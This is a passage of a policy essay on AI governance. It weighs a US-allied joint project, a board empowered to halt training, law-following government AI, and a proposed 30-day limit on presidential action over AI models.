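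In return, the United States would get the allies' money and researchers, and first claim on their chips. The money could matter, because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If this offer didn't persuade Washington, the allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines. Forethought thinks Washington is more likely to agree if its leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly. Such leaders would take the subject more seriously, but they would also have the most to lose by sharing control. Sealed copies would be easier for Washington to accept, though every copy abroad is another one that China could try to steal.

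A board that can stop training will sometimes slow the project down, as intended. It wouldn't expose the models to theft. A president might welcome it as protection against an accident, at least if he could choose its members.

Law-following AI could slow the government's adoption of AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues call perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. Generals would also worry about an enemy whose AI had no such limits. But law-following AI should win political support more easily than a joint project, because few politicians want to argue that government AI should break the law.

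The 30-day law would reduce speed and security only slightly. A president could still act at once if spies were stealing a model through an allied company, and would then have a month to persuade Congress. The law would be hard to pass, because the president would probably veto it and the Democrats who take over Congress in January would need Republican votes to override him.

It might help if the law took effect only after the next presidential election, since neither party knows who will be in office then. Congress did something similar in 1947, when it proposed limiting presidents to two elected terms but exempted Harry Truman, who was then president. A law that took effect in January 2029 would leave allies unprotected for two years, but the current president would not have to give up anything, and each party would have reason to want the law in case the other won.
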